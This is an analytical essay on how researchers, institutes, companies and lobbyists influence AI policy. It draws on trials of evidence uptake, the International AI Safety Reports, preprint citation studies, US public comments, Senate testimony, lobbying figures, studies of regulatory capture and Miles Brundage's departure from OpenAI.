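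In the control group, 31.7% of towns adopted the policy. Attending the session raised that by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised adoption by about four points, or one extra town for roughly every 25 invitations.

A companion experiment with 764 officials, most of them mayors, tested whether they wanted research. The officials received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, which they could trade for the results of studies of early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials moved their beliefs towards the results, though about a quarter didn't change their minds. They gave more weight to larger studies, but not as much as the difference in sample size justified.

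These results are encouraging for people who write policy papers, but the researchers picked an easy case. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and a Brazilian mayor has the authority to order them. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well, and that mayors might have trusted a different host less. An AI licensing law would have to pass a legislature and would face opposition from companies, and nobody has run randomised trials of one. One finding does carry over to AI policy, which is that officials sometimes fail to act because they don't know about research that is already published. Two thirds of the control towns weren't sending the letters, although the studies supporting them were public.

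Officials don't always adopt even changes they have tested themselves. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run, mostly on the wording of letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the improved version after only 27% of the trials. The strength of the evidence did little to predict adoption. Whether the city was already sending the message mattered far more. Cities adopted the improved version after 67% of trials on an existing message, but after only 12% of trials that had required a new one.

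OpenAI's system cards outlasted its AGI Readiness team for much the same reason. An outside researcher who wants better safety reporting may therefore do better to propose an extra question for a form companies already fill in than to design a new agency.

Policy is harder to influence in Congress than in a town hall, because a single congressional office can't enact anything. In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues report what they describe as the first randomised trial of a way to increase Congress's use of research. The trial, on child and family policy, involved 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. Staff asked each office assigned to the programme what it was working on and what it needed to know. They then matched the office with a team of researchers, whom they had trained in how Congress works and in lobbying rules, and set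 up meetings. The control offices received only research material that was already public.

In the six months after the programme began in April 2019, programme offices were 23% more likely than control offices to introduce a child or family bill containing research language. The two groups were equally likely to introduce child or family bills overall, so the programme changed what the bills contained, not the number of offices introducing them. Staff in the programme also valued research 7% more highly as a way of understanding an issue. They placed no more value on it as a direct basis for a decision, or for what the researchers call tactical use, finding support for a position the office already holds.

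The count of research language was generous, because a bill that only called for a new study could qualify. In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023), two of the same researchers argue that the quality of a bill's research terms matters as well as their presence, and they single out bills that refer to particular study designs, such as a randomised trial. An introduced bill may also never pass, so the trial can't show that any law changed or that any family is better off.

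The effect on the researchers may be more relevant to a career. Researchers in the programme kept up their contact with policymakers during the trial, while those in the control group, who received standard training material, had less contact as it went on. Academics who want to influence legislation seem to need someone to introduce them to policymakers, and most university departments don't employ anyone to do that.

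Only one of these experiments was about AI. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators, nearly all of them. Some received a message about AI built around a story, and others received one built around expert information. The stories engaged legislators at least as well as the expert information did. Engagement meant actions such as following a link, which is a much weaker outcome than adopting a policy. Still, the result suggests that researchers with sound technical papers have no automatic advantage over campaigners who tell good stories.

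Legislators want more contact with researchers. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, by Scott, Collier and colleagues, builds on earlier findings that policymakers use research most when it is timely, relevant and brief, and when they can discuss it with someone. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of state health policy, one participant said, "It would be great if academics contacted us more". Every participant favoured expanding independent research bodies such as the California Health Benefits Review Program, in which University of California academics analyse health insurance bills at the legislature's request, usually within about 60 days. The state sets the deadline and pays for the staff, which helps university researchers work at the legislature's pace.

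### Whose science each party reads

The use of research in Washington also differs by party. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025, *Science*) traced the research that congressional committees and think tanks cite. Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as Republican-controlled ones, and left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely as right-leaning ones. Only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides, according to a summary of the study in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026).

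Part of that gap exists because most papers get few citations of any kind, and a paper cited in only one document can't draw citations from both sides. A citation also doesn't show that the paper changed anybody's mind, because committee staff can look for support after the chairman has decided. But if citations are mostly tactical, a researcher's standing with one side may count for little with the other.

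The study covered policy in general, and AI doesn't yet divide the parties as clearly as climate or health does. The FRONTIER Act, for example, has sponsors from both parties. Someone choosing between institutes should still ask which offices read each institute's reports. A think tank with close ties to one party probably offers excellent access while that party runs the committees, and much less afterwards.

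### The International AI Safety Reports

One answer to divided readership is a document that many governments commission together. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, in November 2023, the governments present agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. An interim version was presented in Seoul in May 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI, chaired the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which came out before a summit in Paris. A second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out before a summit in India.

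| | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing experts | 96 | More than 100 |
| Advisory panel | Nominees of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD | Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations |
| Writers employed by universities | 17 of 28 | 14 of 31 |
| Writers employed by frontier AI companies | None | None |
| Companies that reviewed drafts | 14, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft | 18, including the same four and OpenAI |
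| Scope | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy and copyright | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems |

The table groups the writers listed below the chair and lead writers by the employer printed beside each name. Most of those outside universities worked for nonprofit institutes, such as GovAI, Epoch AI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. This is one of the few places in AI policy where academics and institute staff write the text and companies can only comment on it. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, supplied the secretariat.

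Governments had a say mainly through the panel. In 2025 it included many professors and officials who worked on AI policy, such as Juha Heikkilä of the European AI Office and Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department. The panel advised the chair, but the writers decided what went in. In 2026 the panel gave technical feedback only, and that year's edition doesn't name the United States among the nominating countries, though most of the leading developers are American. Neither edition recommends a policy. The 2026 edition aims to help with what it calls the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof.

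Governments clearly praised the reports, but it is harder to show that they used them. British and French ministers wrote a foreword to the first edition, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second. Narayan, the British AI minister, called it "an essential tool for policymakers and world leaders". This praise is weak evidence of use, because ministers usually speak well of documents that their governments have paid for. Firmer evidence comes from California, where an expert report on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, published in June 2025, cites the first edition. Two of the Californian report's main writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, are also among the writers of the 2026 edition. Bengio chaired one of the expert groups that drafted the EU's code of practice.

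In these cases the text and its writers reached policymakers together, as Dafoe's field building model predicts. Taking part may affect a writer's standing more than it affects the reports. With about 30 people writing and dozens more reviewing, replacing any one writer would change the text very little, but having written a chapter for 30 governments makes an academic much easier for a ministry to find and trust.

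The reports also age quickly. Writing for the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than earlier models on several hard tests, and Bengio had to add a note at the front. The second edition, published in February, estimated that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By November, AI was doing acceptable work on many of the ten-hour freelance projects that Christiano cited. The two measures differ, but an official who relied on the February figure in the autumn would have been badly out of date.

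### Journals, preprints and deadlines

Journals are slower still. Peer review can take six months to two years, according to Suh, Bang and Han's *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025). At that pace, a journal that received an article about the White House Accord on the day of its signing, 29 September 2026, would publish it between March 2027 and September 2028, after the companies' internal standards are due in January 2027.

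Researchers get around this with preprints, papers that they post online before peer review. Suh and Byrne found that preprint citations in AI policy literature rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. That literature consists of scholarly articles rather than white papers and regulations, although Tran and colleagues describe it as "AI policy documents". In an earlier version of the study, Suh and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, for "AI" and "policy", and counted the articles that cited at least one paper on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. They state that they did not look at official policy documents.

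| Year | United States | Europe | South Korea | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 3.7% |
| 2018 | 31.4% | 15.8% | 12.5% | 24.0% |
| 2021 | 43.6% | 31.3% | 41.3% | 38.0% |
| 2023 | 50.4% | 40.9% | 44.9% | 45.4% |
| 2024 | 37.8% | 38.4% | 42.2% | 38.5% |

The last column combines the articles from the three regions, and its figures are close to the 5% and 40% in the later version. The share peaked in 2023 and then fell. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (Miura and Sakata, 2026) found that nearly one in five journal articles of all kinds cited a preprint in 2021, when that share peaked. The AI policy articles cited preprints about twice as often.

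The search terms may explain some of the difference. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. A search for "AI" and "policy" could therefore pick up engineering papers unrelated to government, and engineers cite arXiv constantly. The study shows that scholars who write about AI and policy, loosely defined, have come to rely on preprints, but it doesn't show that governments have.

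Tran and colleagues offer better evidence that preprints reach officials. They collected 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, advocacy groups and others had sent to US federal agencies about 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles in those comments, 41.9% were to preprints. The researchers wrote that this matches Suh and Byrne's figure almost exactly, but Suh and Byrne measured the share of articles that cite at least one preprint, not the share of citations. An article with 80 references counts in full toward their figure even if only one is a preprint.

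Preprints have not been through peer review. Of the 921 different preprints in the comments, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. Some of the others were probably still under review, and peer review misses plenty of errors. But Suh and colleagues warn that policymakers and journalists can't always tell a reviewed paper from an unreviewed one. University researchers can reduce the problem by posting a preprint immediately and also submitting the paper to a journal, as is now common in AI.

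Slow journals are a weaker reason to avoid universities than they were ten years ago. But the research itself still takes months, and professors also teach, apply for grants and build a record that other professors will judge. Their departments reward original findings more than useful summaries of known ones, though committee staffers often want the summaries. To keep up with policy, academics have to choose questions before officials ask them, which takes good contacts or luck.

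### How nonprofit institutes work

Institutes use the same skills but time their work to officials' schedules. Their staff follow bills, consultations and agency plans, and pick questions that someone will have to decide within the next few months. They usually ask colleagues and a few outside experts to check a draft, which takes days or weeks. Staff then take the finished paper to the people concerned, answer their questions and sometimes offer wording for a bill. Crowley and colleagues tested something close to this routine in Congress, so the modest effect they found on bills is the best available estimate of what it can achieve.

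The dispute over Anthropic's leaked bill shows how nonprofit institutes can respond faster than universities. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI contributed his comparison of the bill with the FRONTIER Act while the dispute was still going on. A law professor might have written a more thorough analysis for a journal, but it would have appeared after Congress had moved on. Writing quick commentary is Bullock's job, while the many academics who now write it do so on top of the work that counts for promotion.

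Institutes are also closer to officials because they exchange staff with them. Saif Khan researched the chip industry at CSET before he joined the government and worked on chip export controls. By 2025 he represented the United States on the advisory panel for Bengio's report. His career is close to the one Dafoe had in mind. He began by writing papers on a narrow technical subject that few people in Washington then understood, so the government had few others to hire when it needed that expertise.

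The drawback of working at an institute is greater dependence on funders. Most institutes live on grants that last a few years, so a researcher whose grant runs out may have to find another subject or another job, while a tenured professor keeps a salary and can continue with an unfashionable question. In its early years, CSET could have closed if Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support. RAND's contracts with US agencies let officials choose many of its questions, which makes them more likely to listen to the results but makes it harder for RAND to study something they would rather not hear about. Funding also shapes university research, some of which AI companies pay for, but universities have many other sources of income.

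A nonprofit institute suits researchers who want to answer the questions officials are asking now and can accept some limits from a funder's priorities. A university is better for questions that officials aren't asking yet, or that would put off every likely funder. A think tank inside a university, such as CSET, can offer some of the advantages of both.

### GovAI's claims about its alumni

Institutes have to persuade donors that they matter, so most publish claims about their impact. GovAI, which Dafoe founded, bases much of its claim on the people it trains. It tells prospective fellows that earlier fellows have gone on to work in government, at leading AI companies and at other think tanks. This claim reflects the field building model, and outsiders can check parts of it.

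The claim is true of some prominent people. Jade Leung worked at GovAI before her posts at OpenAI and in the British government, and Dafoe went to Google DeepMind. The claim that GovAI's experts get consulted also holds up. Sam Manning of GovAI helped write both International AI Safety Reports, and GovAI reviewed drafts of both. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, helped write the first edition and informally reviewed the second, as did Dafoe. But about 30 nonprofit organisations reviewed the 2026 edition, so GovAI's involvement is evidence of a good reputation more than of special influence over the text.

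It is much less clear how much GovAI added. Leung had already led a team at OpenAI before she joined the British government, which might have hired her for that alone. GovAI also chooses its fellows from many applicants, so the fellows would probably have done well elsewhere. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly missed a place, as proposed earlier for government fellowships, would help here too. GovAI must know who those applicants were, and finding out where they work now would take little more than a month of an analyst's time.

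A job title is also only an intermediate result. A former fellow in a ministry may spend years on subjects that never come to a decision. One who joins an AI company may make its releases safer, or may mostly help it argue against regulation, and either would count as a success on GovAI's list. To support Dafoe's 80%, an institute would need to show decisions that went differently because its people took part. The best cases would be those where an official can name the person who gave the advice and say what the ministry had planned to do before hearing it.

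## Who gets heard: testimony, public comments, meetings and lobbying

Officials rarely name the adviser who changed their minds, but governments publish a lot about who approached them. In the United States, anyone can look up who commented on a proposed rule, who testified before a Senate committee and what a company spent on lobbying. These records show who was heard. Showing that this changed a decision takes other evidence, which is much scarcer.

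### Public comments on AI rules

US agencies that invite comments on a draft rule must consider them before finalizing the rule. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only collecting ideas. Tran and colleagues counted the preprints in such comments and compared the evidence that different kinds of commenters supply.

The researchers began with 13,698 comments in 40 dockets, the public files that ten agencies kept on AI proposals and requests for information. They dropped comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and duplicates from letter-writing campaigns. They then used an AI model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664 comments, and tested the model against comments they had marked up by hand.

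Long comments have room for more references, so the researchers used a regression to compare comments of equal length. The regression also adjusted for differences between dockets and between organisations that comment often. By this estimate, a typical business comment had four citations. The table shows each group's citations as a multiple of the business figure, which is set at 1.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government sources | Legal sources |
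|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6 (n.s.) | 1.2 (n.s.) |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8 (n.s.) |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.1 (n.s.) | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The differences marked "n.s." (not significant) could be due to chance. The universities' figure for research articles is also imprecise, since the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 4.6 to 14.6.

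The universities' lead comes almost entirely from citing research papers. They cited only slightly more legal sources than businesses did, though an agency that expects a lawsuit needs those too. Trade associations cited about as much research as businesses but over three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies send loosely sourced comments and leave the legal case to their associations. A professor who wants an agency to act on a finding might benefit from writing the comment with a lawyer.

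Of 779 commenters, 56% cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 made 55% of all the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so heavy self-citation isn't limited to industry. Universities' own work made up 40% of the works they cited, against 16% for businesses. But a Stanford professor who cites an unconnected researcher in another Stanford department counts as citing Stanford's own work, which makes large universities look more inward-looking than they are.

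All of this measures the evidence supplied to regulators. Tran and colleagues say they don't know what effect the citations had, partly because many of the dockets haven't yet led to a rule. They also left out dockets to which the government never responded, which excludes cases where an agency ignored everybody. A company that cites little may still have useful evidence. OpenAI can describe its own test results without citing anything, and an official may care more about those than about a dozen papers.

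### What agencies do with comments

An agency may cite a comment in its final rule without having changed the rule in response. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), which Tran and colleagues summarise, covers 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' citations to comments were not accompanied by any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency disregarded the comments it received, so Love thinks officials write careful replies to protect themselves and then keep the rule they wanted.

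*When Will They Listen?*, an older study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, while substantive requests succeeded much less often. Comments on a rule's legal basis drew the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy, which fits Love's explanation.

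In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) matched 70,075 comments on 36 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings to the individual obligations they addressed, such as a threshold, a deadline or a reporting duty. They then compared the draft rules with the final ones. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the rest.

That gap could mean that comments work, or that contentious or badly drafted rules attract many comments and would be rewritten anyway. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the gap shrank and chance could explain what remained. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. Opposition didn't seem to matter much either, because the agency revised 62% of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter.

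Political scientists disagree about whether comments from businesses influence rules more than other comments do. Fan and Yao cite a study by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee in which business comments influenced final rules and other comments didn't, while Tran and colleagues cite early studies that found little sign of a business advantage. None of this work concerns AI rules, of which there are still few.

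Better comments seem more likely to get noticed. Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, looked at comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The commission responded more to better comments, and no more to committee chairs than to other members. However, Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment, and Love's results suggest that such citations usually come with no change in the text. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

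A researcher's comment probably has the best chance if it asks for a small, precise correction, such as a better way to count computing power in a reporting threshold. Larger changes have to be proposed earlier, because the agency has usually chosen its approach by the time a draft is public. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research in which organised interests had extensive influence before the formal comment stage as well as during it. A university department may not hear of a proposal until the draft is published.

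### Witnesses in the Senate

Anyone can submit a public comment, but witnesses need an invitation to testify at a congressional hearing. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but the appendix, which lists every witness's affiliation, supports a weaker claim.

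Eight of the 21 came from the technology industry alone, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Five others were academics, two of whom had past roles elsewhere. Three represented the news media, and one was New Hampshire's secretary of state. William Saunders had left OpenAI, and Margaret Mitchell was an AI ethics researcher who had worked at Google. Leach puts the last two, Gary Marcus of New York University and Yoshua Bengio, under both academia and the technology industry, so the totals for those groups depend on how they are counted. Both had helped to found AI companies, but they came to warn senators about AI's risks.

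| Marcus and Bengio counted as | Technology industry | Academia | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics only | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Industry only | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 6 |

The last row adds up to 23 because it counts two people twice. Industry's share of witnesses is 38% or 48%, depending on the coding. Counting the four witnesses at the last hearing as industry, since each had worked at a technology company or sat on the board of one, raises it to 14 of 21, or 67%. Leach's text gives ten of sixteen, which doesn't match the list. Three of the eight industry witnesses ran small companies that make or detect synthetic media and spoke only about election deepfakes, and their interests aren't the same as OpenAI's.

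Academics did quite well by this measure. At each of the first three hearings, on AI legislation in general, senators heard at least one professor alongside the executives. Almost no witnesses came from nonprofit institutes, unless one counts Helen Toner of CSET, whom Leach classes as an academic. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, spoke at the last hearing, on "insiders' perspectives", which suggests that time inside a company can get a researcher invited to testify after leaving it.

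Leach argues that the senators adopted the industry's view of AI: that it will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it and that American companies have to lead. Leach's evidence is quotations in which senators sound like executives, but the order of events doesn't always fit. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia telling the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker had used it at the first hearing, four months before Dally testified. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor known for warning about its dangers.

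Licensing is a better example of what testimony can do. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Altman and Marcus both proposed a new agency to oversee AI, and Altman wanted it to license the most capable models. That September, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law with an independent licensing body. The witnesses may have helped put licensing on the agenda, but Congress never passed such a law.

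### Lobbying and campaign money

A company that employs lobbyists can approach officials without an invitation. US law requires lobbyists to report every quarter how much they earned or spent, which subjects they raised and which parts of government they contacted. They don't have to name the officials they spoke to or say which side they took.

More than 3,500 federal lobbyists worked on AI issues in 2025, according to *Generative Influence*, a report on five years of these filings by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Sludge (2026) gives the exact figure as 3,570, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. The number has grown by nearly 170% in three years, according to Public Citizen, and 200 software and services companies account for 30% of the total. The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, even a hospital group's lobbyist who raised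 AI once. Some of the longer-term growth probably also comes from existing work being relabelled as AI. AI barely appeared in filings in the 2000s, according to Truthout, although defence companies were already selling autonomous systems.

The newer AI companies are catching up with older technology firms in lobbying spending. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the companies' own figures for July to September 2026 as $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Each figure was a company record. Apple spent $3.1 million in the same quarter, and Google regularly spends more than that, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

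The three companies' figures add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog Project On Government Oversight put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying law's. Industry-wide estimates are also inconsistent. Lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI work in the last quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on the year before. That growth implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the later "record", so the two totals can't be using the same definition. Spending is clearly rising, but the exact rate is uncertain.

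Anthropic's spending in that quarter would pay twelve GovAI research fellows in Washington for a year at the top of the advertised range. The three companies' combined spending over two such quarters would exceed the annual budget of the US government's AI testing centre.

The money also buys a wide range of contacts. In the second quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, which Fortune (2026) describes as one for every two members of Congress. Most of these lobbyists also handle subjects such as tax and antitrust, but few universities could send even one person to talk about AI every week.

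Big technology companies spend much more on elections than on lobbying. They put more than $190 million into super PACs for the 2026 midterm elections, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight Project. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they don't coordinate with candidates. The nine companies on the group's list spent about $20 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. Universities and most think tanks can't do the same, because US law bars charities from taking part in election campaigns. A researcher who thinks elections will decide AI policy would have to work for a campaign or a political advocacy group.

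Public Citizen's claim that the surge in AI lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI" is hard to establish, because Congress fails to pass most bills regardless of who lobbies against them. In *Behind closed doors*, a lecture on tracking lobbyists, the political scientist Garlick (2026) says "we know little about how they influence legislation".

The industry has also lost some fights. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Large technology companies had lobbied for the ban, and Anthropic had lobbied against it. So Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Most of it may be, but we can't tell from the public filings because they don't record positions.

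### Meetings with officials

A list of meetings would show more directly who gets officials' time, but the United States has no general one. The main exception is the White House office that reviews major rules, which publishes the names of outside groups that come to discuss them. *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (Rojas, April 2026) reported that AI companies were also courting officials in Europe, where the records are better.

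European commissioners, their close advisers and the heads of the Commission's departments have to publish their meetings with lobbyists. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI in the Commission's records for 2023, when the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups had 12 and academics had one. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl have estimated that the digital industry spent €151 million on EU lobbying in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. These figures cover all digital issues, not only AI.

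The figure of one meeting understates academics' access, because the 2023 list left out meetings with the more junior officials who did much of the drafting, and academics also sat on the Commission's expert groups. Companies had 87% of the meetings but did not get everything they wanted. In the final weeks of the talks, France, Germany, Italy and some companies wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules for developers of general-purpose models, but the Act put binding duties on those developers.

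British departments publish lists of their ministers' meetings every quarter, usually with only a few words on the subject of each. Counting AI meetings by type of organisation means combining the departments' lists and guessing which meetings were about AI. Britain's register of lobbyists helps little, because it covers consultants who lobby for paying clients but not companies' own policy staff, and it doesn't record spending.

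*Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of three countries, found that individuals sent 36% of the responses to Australia's open consultation on AI, firms 24% and nonprofits 14%. The mix of respondents varied a lot between the countries, partly because of how each government publicised and designed its consultation. According to the study's full title, policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens' concerns, so sending a large share of the responses evidently doesn't bring a large share of the influence.

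One meeting with the right person can matter more than hundreds of written responses. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which effectively stopped the sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company announced that the government would grant the licences. Officials also linked the decision to trade talks with China, so the dates don't prove that Huang changed the president's mind. Very few researchers in any setting ever get to make their case to a president in person.

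Researchers' meetings are usually with staff, as in the trial by Crowley and colleagues, where they put more research language into bills.

### Measuring regulatory capture

Unequal access worries people mainly because it could lead to regulatory capture. To show capture, a researcher has to establish that the industry influenced a rule and that the public was worse off as a result. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match one group's wishes without capture, since officials may have reached the same view on their own.

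For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about how the industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned academic capture, which includes influence through research funding, and nine mentioned information management. Seven mentioned the industry's social status, and seven mentioned its influence over the media.

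These numbers show how many of the 17 experts held each opinion two years ago, not how often each channel is used. The experts may also have named the same channels because they read the same newspapers. Still, their ranking suggests a weakness in the lobbying data. If influence works mostly by deciding which questions get asked, quarterly spending reports will miss much of it. The experts most feared that capture would leave the country with weak AI regulation or none. This is hard to test, because Congress might have passed nothing even without capture.

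*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture, from lobbying and private meetings to hyping technology and ignoring existing law. It identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, and that it is red tape, in 15.

The total depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. They drew 25 at random from their own collection of articles about AI regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 but only two of the 75, so it would seem pervasive in AI policy to someone who read only the first set and rare to someone who read only the second. Reuters reporters write about lawsuits and summits, which they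 can observe, but they seldom see private meetings.

The labels were also a matter of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, they had no label in common. They then agreed on a final set through discussion, which is normal procedure, but another pair of readers might well have ended up with 180 instances or 300.

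Such a sample can show which tactics journalists have reported and which arguments go with them, and so can help people write conflict-of-interest rules. It can't show how much capture there is, whether a tactic worked, or whether the problem is growing. Articles from around the 2025 Paris summit averaged about three mechanisms each, up from two at the earlier events, but a change in what Reuters chose to cover could explain the rise. Birhane and colleagues say they don't try to measure the extent of capture or its causes, so their conclusion that policymakers should treat it as "an emergency" goes further than their data.

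The list also doesn't record whether the public gained or lost. One of the 27 mechanisms is direct involvement in rulemaking, defined as helping to develop law or policy without a legal mandate. Anthropic's draft AI bill would probably qualify, but so would a bill from a company that wanted stricter rules than Congress did. Deciding whether Anthropic's draft was an attempt at capture requires some idea of what Congress would have written without it. The FRONTIER Act gives a rough idea, because its sponsors introduced it three months before the draft leaked. If Congress passes an AI safety law, researchers can compare its text with both bills.

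## Independence, conflicts of interest and freedom to publish

Researchers at AI companies such as Anthropic know their employer's newest systems better than anyone outside, but the employer profits from those systems and can stop them publishing. University professors and other outside researchers can usually say what they think, though they often rely on older and less detailed information. Choosing a job therefore partly means choosing between access and freedom to speak, and legislators and other listeners consider that choice when deciding how much to believe a researcher.

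### Why Brundage left OpenAI

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 because he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry and publish more freely. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he struggled to publish on all the topics he thought important. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own, but said "the constraints have become too much".

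He also wanted to be less biased. He had tried to judge OpenAI impartially but found this difficult while working closely with its staff every day, and he was sure some bias remained. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with so much money at stake.

His warnings also carried less weight than he wanted. He believed that AI was improving very quickly and that policymakers needed to act sooner, but people often dismissed such claims "as hype when they come from industry". This had come to matter more to him. He used to tell effective altruists that forecasting AI progress wasn't necessarily the best use of their time, because many good policies don't depend on exact dates. He had since decided that most policymakers won't act until they think a problem is urgent, so someone credible has to show them that it is.

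Brundage admitted that he would lose some information by leaving. As an example, he said that staff at the leading companies had realised that a model can do better if it uses more computing power while it answers, not just during training. Public analysis of what this meant for policy had only recently begun in earnest. An outsider could easily have gone on recommending rules that count only the computing power used in training, as the threshold in President Biden's order did.

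Brundage thought the loss was bearable because the gap between what the companies had and what the public could use was small. It has since widened. Anthropic's staff now work with a stronger model that the company doesn't plan to release, so a researcher who leaves today gives up more than he did.

He still recommended OpenAI to most people who could get a job there, because he thought every role shaped the company's culture and he wanted some staff to push for good policy positions from inside.

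In *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), OpenAI's spokesperson said that independent research would let Brundage have an impact "on a wider scale". Meyer suggested another motive, noting that OpenAI had hired senior political figures above or beside Brundage and narrowed his job over the years. Losing his economics team may have been what finally led him to leave. Brundage didn't respond to Meyer's questions. His farewell post thanks Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for comments on an earlier version, so it probably understates any quarrel.

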